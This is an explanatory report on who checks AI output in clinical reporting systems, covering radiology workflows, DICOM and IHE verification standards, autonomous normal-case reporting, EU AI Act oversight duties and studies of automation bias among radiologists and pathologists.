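# Who checks AI output inside clinical reporting systems

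## How an AI output gets into a clinical report

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) tells the doctor who ordered a scan what it shows. The report usually has a findings section, which describes the image part by part, and ends with a short conclusion called the impression. Until recently a person dictated all of it. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now also move a scan up the queue, draw a box round a suspected fracture, fill in a measurement, or write the whole report for a radiologist to edit. Here, "AI output" means anything of this sort that a tool adds to the clinician's software. Somebody has to check it before another doctor acts on it, and how hard it is to check depends a good deal on the form of the output.

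Most such tools are in radiology. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) covers all 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled medical devices that the US regulator, the FDA, recorded from September 1995 to December 2025. The FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them (76.5%), according to a release from GigHz (2026), the software company that Golshani founded; the pathology panel reviewed nine. These authorisations allow a device to be marketed but do not show how many hospitals use it. Golshani attributes radiology's lead to the digital images, common file standards and systems for carrying scans to the person reading them that it already had, though the study did not test this explanation.

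### One chest X-ray, from scanner to patient record

In its 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the Royal College of Radiologists, the UK professional body, sets out the route an image should take. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany.

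A radiographer takes the X-ray and marks the examination complete in the radiology information system (RIS), the software that holds orders and the list of scans awaiting a report. The image goes to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays medical images. The PACS forwards a copy to the AI tool before the radiologist has seen the image. The Mainz tool looks for ten kinds of abnormality, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space), and returns its result about five minutes after the examination.

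Under the UK draft, marks and text go to the PACS, while the names of any abnormalities go to the RIS with a notice that the analysis is complete. This notice releases the X-ray into the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. The Royal College of Radiologists calls the notice essential for patient safety. Without it, a radiologist could read and report the image before the AI output existed, and would then have to decide whether to reopen the report, with a risk of anchoring (being pulled towards the first answer seen). The radiologist first sees the output in the worklist, as a word such as "haemorrhage" in a column or an alert beside the case, and can therefore see it before seeing the image.

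When the radiologist opens the case, the PACS viewer shows the X-ray. The AI's marks appear either as a layer that the radiologist can switch off or as a "secondary capture", a copy of the X-ray with the marks burned in.

The next stage is the reporting system, the software in which a clinician dictates, edits and signs a report. In Mainz, it opens a template that already contains the AI's findings, such as a pleural effusion in the left lower field with medium probability. The radiologist can correct the location or probability, add a severity, click "reject AI finding" or "add to final report", and enter anything the tool missed. The radiologist then signs off, making the report final and taking responsibility for it. The report then goes to the hospital's records and back to the PACS, where the doctor who ordered the X-ray reads it.

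Jorg and colleagues point out that when an AI tool sends its results straight to the PACS, every PACS user can open them before a radiologist has validated them. They warn that a doctor without radiology training might then treat a patient for a lung nodule that the tool marked in error. Their own department shows the marked images only to radiologists.

### What each kind of output leaves to check

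A triage tool reorders the worklist so that suspected emergencies come up first, but it doesn't write any of the report. The radiologist checks its suggestion by reading the case. The danger is to the patients it leaves at the bottom of the list. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, cites a simulation in which the average time to a report for X-rays with a pneumothorax fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, although the longest waits could grow unless the department added safeguards. In a real deployment on CT scans that showed clots in the lung arteries, the time fell less, from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.

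A mark or a score on the image takes more work. The reader has to look at the marked spot, decide whether it shows a real abnormality, and then search the rest of the image as though the mark were not there. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiology down because someone must check every detection to sort the true from the false. A prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays, which *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also cites, partly supports this. Where the tool detected an abnormality, reading took 18.6 seconds with AI and 18.4 without. Where it detected none, reading time fell from 13.1 seconds to 10.8 with AI, but a relaxed reader has no mark on those images to prompt a second look.

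Some tools put a measurement directly into a field of the report. *Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements* (Mehdiratta, Duda and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the University of Pennsylvania that outlines the liver and spleen on CT scans and passes their volume and density into the reporting template. It analysed 3,920 scans in ten months and found signs of fatty liver in 339. To verify the number, a radiologist has to open the coloured overlay in the PACS and see whether the outline follows the organ. The number's definition needs checking too. In Mehdiratta and colleagues' example, a reader given the diameter of the aorta, the body's main artery, may not know whether it is in millimetres or centimetres, or whether it includes the vessel wall, unless both systems share a definition. Automatic transfer prevents copying errors, but it also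 means that nobody has to look at the number in order to copy it.

Other software writes the impression from findings that the radiologist has dictated. The radiologist has already read the images, so checking the impression means comparing it with the dictated findings to see whether it has dropped a finding, changed left to right, or made a cautious phrase sound certain. One such product, Mosaic Reporting, also inserts a follow-up recommendation when the radiologist describes a finding such as a lung nodule, and the radiologist must confirm that the recommendation suits the patient.

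Radiologists now work this way on a large scale. Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced on 18 November 2026 that radiologists were reporting more than 100,000 examinations a day in the software, and that the number of users had grown from about 40 in spring 2025 to more than 2,200. These figures come from the vendor, whose parent company, Radiology Partners, also supplies the radiologists. The daily count includes every examination reported in the software, whether or not AI wrote the report.

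The most extensive AI output is a full draft report, which AI writes from the images before the radiologist has dictated anything. A RadNet radiologist quoted by Imaging Technology News (2026) describes opening a case in another product, Reporting Pro, and finding the findings, measurements and a preliminary report already in place. Mosaic Clinical Technologies says that its own drafting models, which are still investigational and not for sale in the United States, had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, at an average of more than 37,000 a day. The drafts go into the report without copying and pasting.

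Each sentence of such a draft is a claim about the image, and the reader has to check every one against the image, including reassuring ones such as "no pneumothorax". Checking the sentences won't reveal an abnormality that the draft omits. To find one, the reader has to read the whole image, which is the work the draft might seem to save.

The Mainz template is not quite a full draft, but a trial of it gives an idea of how much time prefilling can save. Three trainee radiologists reported 60 chest X-rays, seeing the AI's marks each time. A report took 66.8 seconds on average when the template was already filled in, and 85.6 seconds when they entered the findings in an empty one. Two senior radiologists rated the reports about equally correct, at 4.40 and 4.41 out of 5. The trial was small and took place at the start of the shift, without time pressure.

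### How output travels, and what happens to its unverified status

AI output moves between systems through two families of standards: DICOM, for medical images and the data attached to them, and HL7, for messages such as orders and results. The most important DICOM format here is the structured report (DICOM SR), which is a data file, not the document a radiologist signs. It stores each finding, location and measurement as a separate coded item with its own identifier, so a reporting system can pick out "pleural effusion, left" and put it in the right field. A secondary capture, another DICOM format, is only a picture, so a reader can only accept or reject it as a whole.

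Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative that publishes agreed ways of using these standards together, covers the display of results in its *AI Results (AIR)* profile (2022). A viewer that follows the profile must let users switch individual results on and off, and must make available the name, version and manufacturer of the algorithm behind each one. The profile cautions that displayed results "may or may not have been previously verified by a human". It also allows for report-writing software that uses results to fill in a draft. But it does not specify how a clinician confirms or contradicts a result, or how a system should label one as preliminary or verified. Adoption is uneven. IHE's own tracker shows that thirteen vendors tested the profile between 2022 and 2025, and that the profile missed its planned move to final status in 2025. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial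 Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that some PACS viewers still depend on secondary captures or on a manufacturer's private format.

A newer profile, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), supplies part of what was missing. Software that follows it records whether the assessor accepted, modified or rejected each AI result, and whether they added one that the tool had missed. When a radiologist accepts a result in a DICOM SR, the software makes a copy, sets its verification flag to "VERIFIED" and attaches the radiologist's name. The PACS then hides the original. Software may take part in the assessment, but for now only a human can verify a DICOM SR.

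All of this happens to the data file, not the report. Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) had asked in *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)*, the proposal that led to the profile, whether reporting software should actively stop unvalidated findings from remaining in a report or passing to other hospital systems. IHE settled the question by placing report-writing software outside the profile's scope. So a finding flagged "unverified" in the PACS can lose that flag when it enters the report.

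Both working systems can obscure what the AI contributed. At Pennsylvania, the template prints AI-filled values in red, but it also uses red for values that a person chose from a list, so readers can't tell them apart by colour. The Mainz pipeline copies the findings, with their locations and probabilities, into the template and then deletes the DICOM SR; the database keeps the content of the final report. Anyone who later wants to know what the tool proposed must rely on the marked image, if the PACS still holds it. *Interactive Multimedia Reporting Technical Considerations*, a 2022 white paper from the health-informatics societies HIMSS and SIIM, called it essential for people who use a report to know when an algorithm made an observation. Unless a hospital adds its own marking, the only evidence of verification in the text is the signature, which covers the whole report, including any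 sentences the radiologist never read.

### Pathology and electrocardiography

Pathology works in much the same way in laboratories that scan their glass slides. A viewer displays the digital slide, a tool may mark a suspicious area or count cells, and the pathologist writes and signs the report in the laboratory's information system. Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, produced automated text long before radiology systems did. For decades they have printed a suggested interpretation on the tracing, commonly with the word "unconfirmed" beside it until a clinician accepts or corrects it. IHE is preparing a machine-readable report standard for radiology, cardiology and pathology, which may make reporting in some of these fields more alike.

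### Wrong flags, missed cases and automation bias

The UK draft would require every AI platform to declare its sensitivity and specificity for each abnormality it looks for. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool marks positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it marks negative. The invented counts below are for a tool that checks 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumothorax.

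| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No flag | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool's sensitivity is 45 out of 50 and its specificity is 855 out of 950, both 90%. But only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, about one in three. If pneumothorax were rarer, at 10 cases per 1,000, the same tool would raise 9 true flags and 99 false ones. To judge how far to believe a flag, a radiologist needs to know both the declared figures and how common the disease is among the department's patients.

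Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the lack of one, against other available evidence. In what researchers often call an error of commission, the clinician follows a wrong suggestion, such as when a radiologist reports an effusion that the tool marked but that is not there. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something the tool did not flag, such as a visible fracture on an X-ray without marks. Errors of omission may be harder to notice. Using the invented counts, a radiologist who believed every flag would be wrong about two times in three and would soon find out. One who took every missing flag as an all-clear would be wrong once in 172 cases and might work for weeks before a mistake became apparent.

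A missing flag is also ambiguous. The tool may have analysed the image and found nothing, missed the abnormality, not been designed to detect it, or never run on that image. IHE's display profile allows a viewer that cannot show a result to "fail silently". The UK draft would reduce the uncertainty by having the platform list the abnormalities its algorithms checked for on each scan and having the PACS show that list to the radiologist.

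## Deciding who checks each kind of output

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool et al., 2024) describes two uses of one chest X-ray algorithm from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. In one, the software runs after a radiologist has signed the report and searches for abnormalities that the report leaves out. In the other, it reports normal X-rays by itself. If the algorithm misses a small pneumothorax after sign-off, the patient is no worse off, because a radiologist has already read the image, but if it misses one while reporting alone, the patient gets a normal report and nobody looks again. A department therefore has to decide who will check the output before it can decide how accurate the tool needs to be.

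| Arrangement | Who sees the output | What they compare it with | Errors nobody is placed to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the image during reading | The radiologist | The image on the screen | An abnormality that both the tool and the radiologist miss |
| AI orders the queue | The radiologist, as an alert or a place in the list | The image, once the case comes up | An urgent case waiting among the routine ones |
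| AI drafts, a clinician signs | The clinician, often before reading the image | The image, if the clinician reads all of it | A finding absent from the draft, if the clinician checks only the draft's sentences |
| AI checks the signed report | A second radiologist, only when the tool and the report disagree | The image and the report | Anything that both missed, or that the report mentions but misjudges |
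| AI takes the place of one of two screening readers | The remaining radiologist, or only the meeting that settles disagreements | The radiologist's own reading | A cancer that the tool scores low and the one radiologist misses |
| AI reports some normal cases alone | No radiologist; the referring doctor receives the report | Nothing at the time | An abnormality in any image that the tool calls normal |

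One product can occupy several rows. The Grand Challenge catalogue of radiology AI describes mammography software from the Berlin company Vara that fills in reports for images it classes as normal. It also issues a warning if the radiologist gives a low suspicion score to an image the software classes as highly suspicious. A department that buys such a product has to assign a check for each function it switches on.

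### One radiologist and one image

When a tool marks an image during reading, the radiologist has the evidence needed to correct the mark on the same screen. AI-STREAM, a prospective study in Korea's breast screening programme, tested this arrangement with a single radiologist reading each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in how many women they called back for more tests, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). The tool and the radiologist can still both miss an abnormality, and automation bias makes this more common than their separate error rates would suggest.

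When a tool sets the order of the queue, a radiologist eventually reads every case, but nobody checks the order. If the tool fails to flag a brain bleed, the radiologist's report will describe the bleed but won't mention that the tool caused the delay. To find such cases, a department has to review its urgent diagnoses and look up where each case was in the queue.

When AI drafts a report, some hospitals have two doctors check it. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital workflow in which radiologists paste the AI's report into their own system and edit it. Junior doctors prepare the initial reports, and senior doctors review and sign them. The second check adds less protection than one might expect if the senior doctor starts from the text, because a finding missing from the AI's draft then looks like the junior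 doctor's considered opinion that nothing was there.

### Checking the report after sign-off

Oxipit's product for checking reports after sign-off compares an algorithm's findings in the image with those a second program extracts from the written report. If the algorithm detects a nodule and the report doesn't mention one, the case goes on a list. Topff and colleagues ran the software retrospectively on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital in Tilburg and a cancer centre in Amsterdam. It listed 5,289, about one in five. A radiologist employed by Oxipit went through the list in under five hours, at about three seconds a case, and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these as clinically relevant, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. The 35 were 25 lung nodules, six pneumothoraces and four consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material). One nodule, on an X-ray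 that a radiologist had reported as normal, turned out to be a metastasis of the patient's ovarian cancer.

That is about 150 listed cases for every confirmed one. Some entries arose because radiologists write tersely, and a phrase like "known extensive disease" doesn't name each abnormality that the algorithm detects. A narrower search gives a much shorter list. Topff and colleagues cite a system that searched only for unreported lung nodules above 6 mm on emergency CT scans. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists added a correction to 34 of those reports.

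The 0.1% does not measure how often radiologists make mistakes, because nobody re-read the 19,815 X-rays that the software passed, and only Oxipit's radiologist, who had no access to earlier scans, looked at the 5,242 that dropped off the list. A report that mentions a nodule but wrongly calls it benign also passes, because the nodule appears in both the image and the text. The software is authorised only for X-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front. Bedside machines usually take them the other way, so most bedside X-rays are never checked, which leaves out many of the sickest patients in the hospital.

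Unlike marks on the image, AI output in this arrangement appears only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion, so it can't anchor that conclusion. The disadvantage is that corrections arrive later. A nodule can usually wait a few days for a corrected report, but a pneumothorax may not be able to, and a study of old cases could not measure how quickly a correction would have reached anyone.

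### AI as a screening reader

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, so AI can take over one reading and still leave a person looking at the image. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish trial, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). But two radiologists read each mammogram in that trial, without seeing the AI results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The comparison therefore estimates what one radiologist and the AI would have found together, and can't show how a radiologist reads when no colleague reads the same image.

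The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists also used the software to support detection. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and the screen-reading workload was 44.2% lower in the AI group.

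Detecting more cancers doesn't show that the lighter check was safe, since the extra ones might have been slow-growing. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found between rounds or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly meets that test, but the result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

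No other arrangement in the table has evidence this strong, but the result comes from one version of the software and one rule, under which at least one radiologist reads every image and a second reads those with a score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one, on past mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of those cancers getting only one reader would have fallen from 12.9% to 6.5%. This was an improvement, but it shows that a software update can change which mammograms get a second reader without anyone in the department deciding to. Neither version gave a score of 10 to more than about 45% of the interval cancers, so most of the cancers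 that screening had missed would still have gone to a single reader.

### Normal reports that no radiologist reads

In September 2026 Vara announced a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. The certificate covers organised screening only, not women with symptoms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main study, PRAIM, did not test the software working alone. In PRAIM, radiologists at 12 German sites read 260,739 women's mammograms with AI support, within ordinary double reading, and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group. A human read every mammogram, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups were not randomised.

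The evidence on chest X-rays is more direct. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal X-rays and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%. A doctor who receives a normal report also needs to know what share of the tool's normal reports are wrong. The review's counts are enough to calculate both figures, and a tool can do well on one but poorly on the other.

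| Setting | Abnormal X-rays called normal | Share of all abnormal X-rays | Share of the tool's normal reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 1,011 | 33% | 0.1% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 749 | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 299 | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 10 | 0.9% | 7.7% |

The Indian tool missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one in a thousand of its normal reports was wrong because so few of the people screened had an abnormality. The Danish tool caught nearly all the abnormal X-rays, but most of the patients were ill, and ten of the 130 X-rays it would have reported on its own were abnormal. In either case, a vendor could quote the more flattering figure. The Danish result still compares well with human reporting. Topff and colleagues note that, by the same standard, the radiologists' own reports had identified only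 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 99.1% for the tool.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such tools are ready for clinical practice, but only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective. The larger of the two, with 575,549 X-rays, had the same first author as the review. In its counts, the AI missed 290 abnormalities and raised no false alarms. No other large study in the review came close to that result on both measures. Five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias. A Danish team estimated in 2024 that AI could report more than 20% of a hospital's chest X-rays on its own, but wanted a prospective trial before any wide deployment, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

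Removing the radiologist also removes the usual way to find mistakes. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that a department then has no radiologists' reports to compare with the tool's. They propose that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. They also note that there is no agreed definition of "normal" for, say, an elderly patient with long-standing lung disease, and that a normal image may not settle the clinical question. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. Autonomous reporting is hypothetical in the UK for now, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign the report.

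Supporters of autonomous reporting compare it with laboratory medicine. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* quotes a chest radiologist who said in a debate at the Radiological Society's 2025 meeting that "a pathologist doesn't re-verify the white blood cell count". That is true, but laboratories regularly run samples of known value through the analyser, which quickly reveals any fault. Radiology's nearest equivalent is re-reading, which takes a radiologist's time.

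Vara's substitute is a monitoring system. Vara says it tracks each site's equipment, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when these move outside set limits. This should detect when a new mammography machine disrupts the algorithm's performance. It is less suited to detecting a slow loss of accuracy. A site that screens 500 women a month might expect to find about three cancers a month, so if the software began to miss one in ten of them, many months could pass before the drop could be distinguished from chance. The rates also cannot identify an individual woman whose mammogram the software wrongly called normal, and she may learn of the error only when she feels a lump.

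### What the authorisation requires of the reader

A regulator authorises a device for a stated use, which specifies the images, the patients and the role of the person reading. Oxipit's, for example, is restricted to one X-ray view. The stated use largely determines the check, because the evidence for safety assumes that the reader carries it out. Vara's software has European approval as decision support, as an independent second reader and now as an autonomous reporter. A hospital that moves from one of these roles to the next takes on a different duty, even if the screen looks the same.

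The clearest case so far among drafting tools is a2z-Drafter. On 12 November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that the tool had been certified under the EU Medical Device Regulation. It detects 182 kinds of finding on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis in adults, and the hospital's reporting system can then turn its list of findings into draft text. The company states that the interpreting physician "independently reviews the complete study" and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Read literally, this means the physician cannot just check the draft's sentences against the relevant slices and sign, which would be the quickest way to use it. A hospital that planned its staffing around that shortcut would be using the product in a way its certification does not support. The physician also has to check the work of two programs, because the reporting system can turn a correct finding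 into a wrong sentence.

In the United States, a2z-Drafter has no clearance from the FDA. Three other developers hold the agency's Breakthrough Device Designation for drafting software, which is meant to speed development and review and does not permit sale:

- Cognita, the AI unit of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, has one for chest X-rays, as Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, reported on 5 March. Mosaic still described its drafting models as investigational in October.
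- Aidoc (2026) announced one for First Read on 25 June. The product analyses chest X-rays broadly, but the designation covers only four life-threatening findings.
- Harrison.ai announced its own in late November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The company described the software as investigational and neither cleared nor approved. By its count, only 16% of devices with the designation have ever gained authorisation.

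The FDA clears chest X-ray software built on the same kind of large, general-purpose model as report-drafting tools. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a September clearance for detecting and locating abnormalities such as nodules and pneumothorax. A clearance to mark an image does not extend to writing the report, even if the underlying models are similar. A US hospital that tries a drafting tool has no cleared use to refer to, so it has to define the check itself in the study protocol.

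### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs a certificate from an outside body, as a2z-Drafter and Vara's software do. Two of the Act's provisions concern checking, and the first applies to the company that supplies the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the supplier to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the supplier to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. This requirement is modest, because a radiologist who is aware of automation bias can still sign a draft that omits a fracture.

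The second provision applies to the hospital, as the organisation using the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. Neither article sets a minimum reading time or a maximum caseload.

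These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. Even then, a model already lawfully on sale can stay on the market without meeting the new obligations unless its design changes significantly, so hospitals may go on using tools outside the rules for years. The framework may also change again, because the Commission has proposed making the medical device rules the main framework for such products, according to another firm, Taylor Wessing.

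Vara presents its monitoring system as the human oversight that the Act requires. It is not yet clear whether regulators will agree. The system oversees each site by bringing radiologists back when the site's figures go wrong. But when the software reports an individual mammogram as normal, no one can disregard or reverse the result before it goes out.

### When a signature amounts to a check

Usually, a clinician signs off on the output. Hospitals have done this for decades with ECGs, where a cardiologist or other trained doctor later "overreads" the machine's unconfirmed text, comparing it with the tracing. But a patient with chest pain can't wait for the overread, so the doctor at the bedside often acts before it, with the machine's text in view. That doctor may be much less practised at reading tracings than the one who eventually signs. Marking the text "unconfirmed" lets the bedside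 doctor know that nobody has checked it, but doesn't provide anyone to check it. Draft radiology reports carry the same risk wherever the doctor who ordered the scan can open them before sign-off. They are also harder to check, because a CT scan runs to hundreds of images, while an ECG usually fits on a page beside its interpretation.

A signature shows that someone checked the output only if the signer had time to do so. Three seconds a case was enough for Oxipit's radiologist to dismiss most of the listed X-rays, because the question was whether one marked spot was real. Checking a draft report against a complete CT scan takes longer. Harrison.ai says that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. Before expecting more cases from each shift, a department hoping for a similar saving should find out whether it comes from less typing or from less time looking at the images.

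The signer also needs access to the full set of images, the earlier scans, the reason for the request and whatever the AI marked. In the Dutch study, the hospitals' radiologists rejected 12 of the 47 findings that Oxipit's radiologist had passed on. They rejected three of these because earlier scans showed the same thing unchanged, which Oxipit's radiologist could not have known.

The signer must also be skilled enough to report the image without the tool. A fluent draft can make a case look easy, and a department may then give it to someone junior. Nash and colleagues also worry that if software removes normal X-rays from radiologists' lists, experienced radiologists will see mostly abnormal ones and may lose their sense of where normal ends, while trainees may never acquire it. They suggest putting some of the normal cases back.

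Finally, the signer needs the authority to reject the output, ask a colleague, or delay a report until the check is finished. Somebody also has to be able to turn the tool off for the whole department. Vara's system turns off its autonomous mode automatically, but most departments will have to name a person, and a deputy for nights and weekends. Otherwise a tool that starts to fail on a Friday evening may keep filling in reports until Monday.

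## How often clinicians follow a wrong output

A radiologist who has the time, images and authority to reject a wrong AI output may still accept it. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving clinicians old cases with known diagnoses, some of them with a wrong AI output.

### Wrong suggestions at every level of experience

Most later work starts from an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

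According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for the moderately experienced group, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the very experienced group. Even the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

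Wrong suggestions probably caused only part of the 60-point fall from about 80% to 20%. Every reading in the experiment came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done alone. The correct suggestions probably raised the 79.7%, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest.

### Cancers that the AI failed to mark

A newer experiment includes the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool from Lunit. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the tool would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14, raised a false alarm in another 14, and was right about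 26 cancers and six normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers without AI and only five or six with it.

By contrast, the readers got better at clearing healthy women whom the tool had wrongly marked. Specificity on those 14 mammograms rose from 21% to 39% with AI. Low scores beside the marks may have reassured the readers. The tool marks any area that scores at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did with AI.

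All the readers worked alone in the first round and with AI in the second, so the AI may not be the reason they found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms on these 28 mammograms in the second round. They could simply have become less willing to recall women. The eye tracking gives some reason to doubt this. Hall (2026) reported in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers searched the images differently only when the AI was wrong, whereas a general change of habit would probably have affected the other mammograms too. Randomising the order of the rounds would have shown which explanation was right.

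Readers in a separate Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied false alarms in the search for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. Each session mixed aided and unaided readings, so practice is unlikely to explain the results. On ten of the scans, the tool had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in an artery.

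The three least experienced readers rated the wrongly marked artery as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with AI, compared with nine times without it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 normal ratings to 14 with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The very experienced readers gave 19 normal ratings both with and without AI. Experience thus protected these readers better than it did the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, although with only three people in each group, one unusually cautious reader could change a group's result.

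The same beginners gained the most from the tool, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

Some radiologists may have deferred to the tool without believing it. Two said they would feel legally obliged to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Many also worried little about aneurysms the tool might miss, because they assumed its maker had tuned it for high sensitivity. Given Taib and colleagues' results, this lack of concern seems more dangerous than following up doubtful marks.

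AI false alarms have misled radiologists on chest X-rays too. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave six radiologists 90 chest X-rays with invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The radiologists raised more false alarms when the AI result was wrong, according to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*.

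### Right answers lost to the AI

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it without the AI. Some studies do not separate these cases from those in which the AI misled the clinician. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

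*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used AI to diagnose lung disease from tissue slides. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses they made with it, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120, or 78%. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Pathologists switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in the other 12 cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 477.

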